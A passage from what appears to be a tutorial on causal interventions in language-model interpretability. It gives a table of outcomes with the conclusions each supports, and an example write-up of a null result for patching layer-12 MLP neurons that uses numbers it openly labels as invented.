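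| The group has an effect, but arbitrary changes of the same size do as much damage | The model is sensitive at this point. There is no evidence that it needs what the group computes. |
| A feature has an effect, but the neurons with the largest weights on it do not | The feature's direction matters. The group may leave out too much of it, or removing the group's other information may offset the loss. |
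| Total and direct effects are negligible for the whole group at every dose, and the positive control worked | The group contributes less than the margin on average, on prompts like these and with these replacement values. |
| Everything is negligible, but the positive control failed | Nothing, because the test could not have found the effect. |

If she obtains the null result in the second-to-last row for a whole layer, she could report it as follows, with invented numbers:

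> On 214 held-out sentences, we replaced the values of all 14,336 MLP neurons in layer 12 with their values from the paired sentence with the other grammatical number. The logit difference changed by 0.03 on average (90% interval −0.08 to 0.14), within the ±0.2 margin we fixed in advance. With later layers frozen, it changed by 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05). Intermediate doses also gave changes within the margin. When we planted an effect of 0.2, the same procedure measured 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30).
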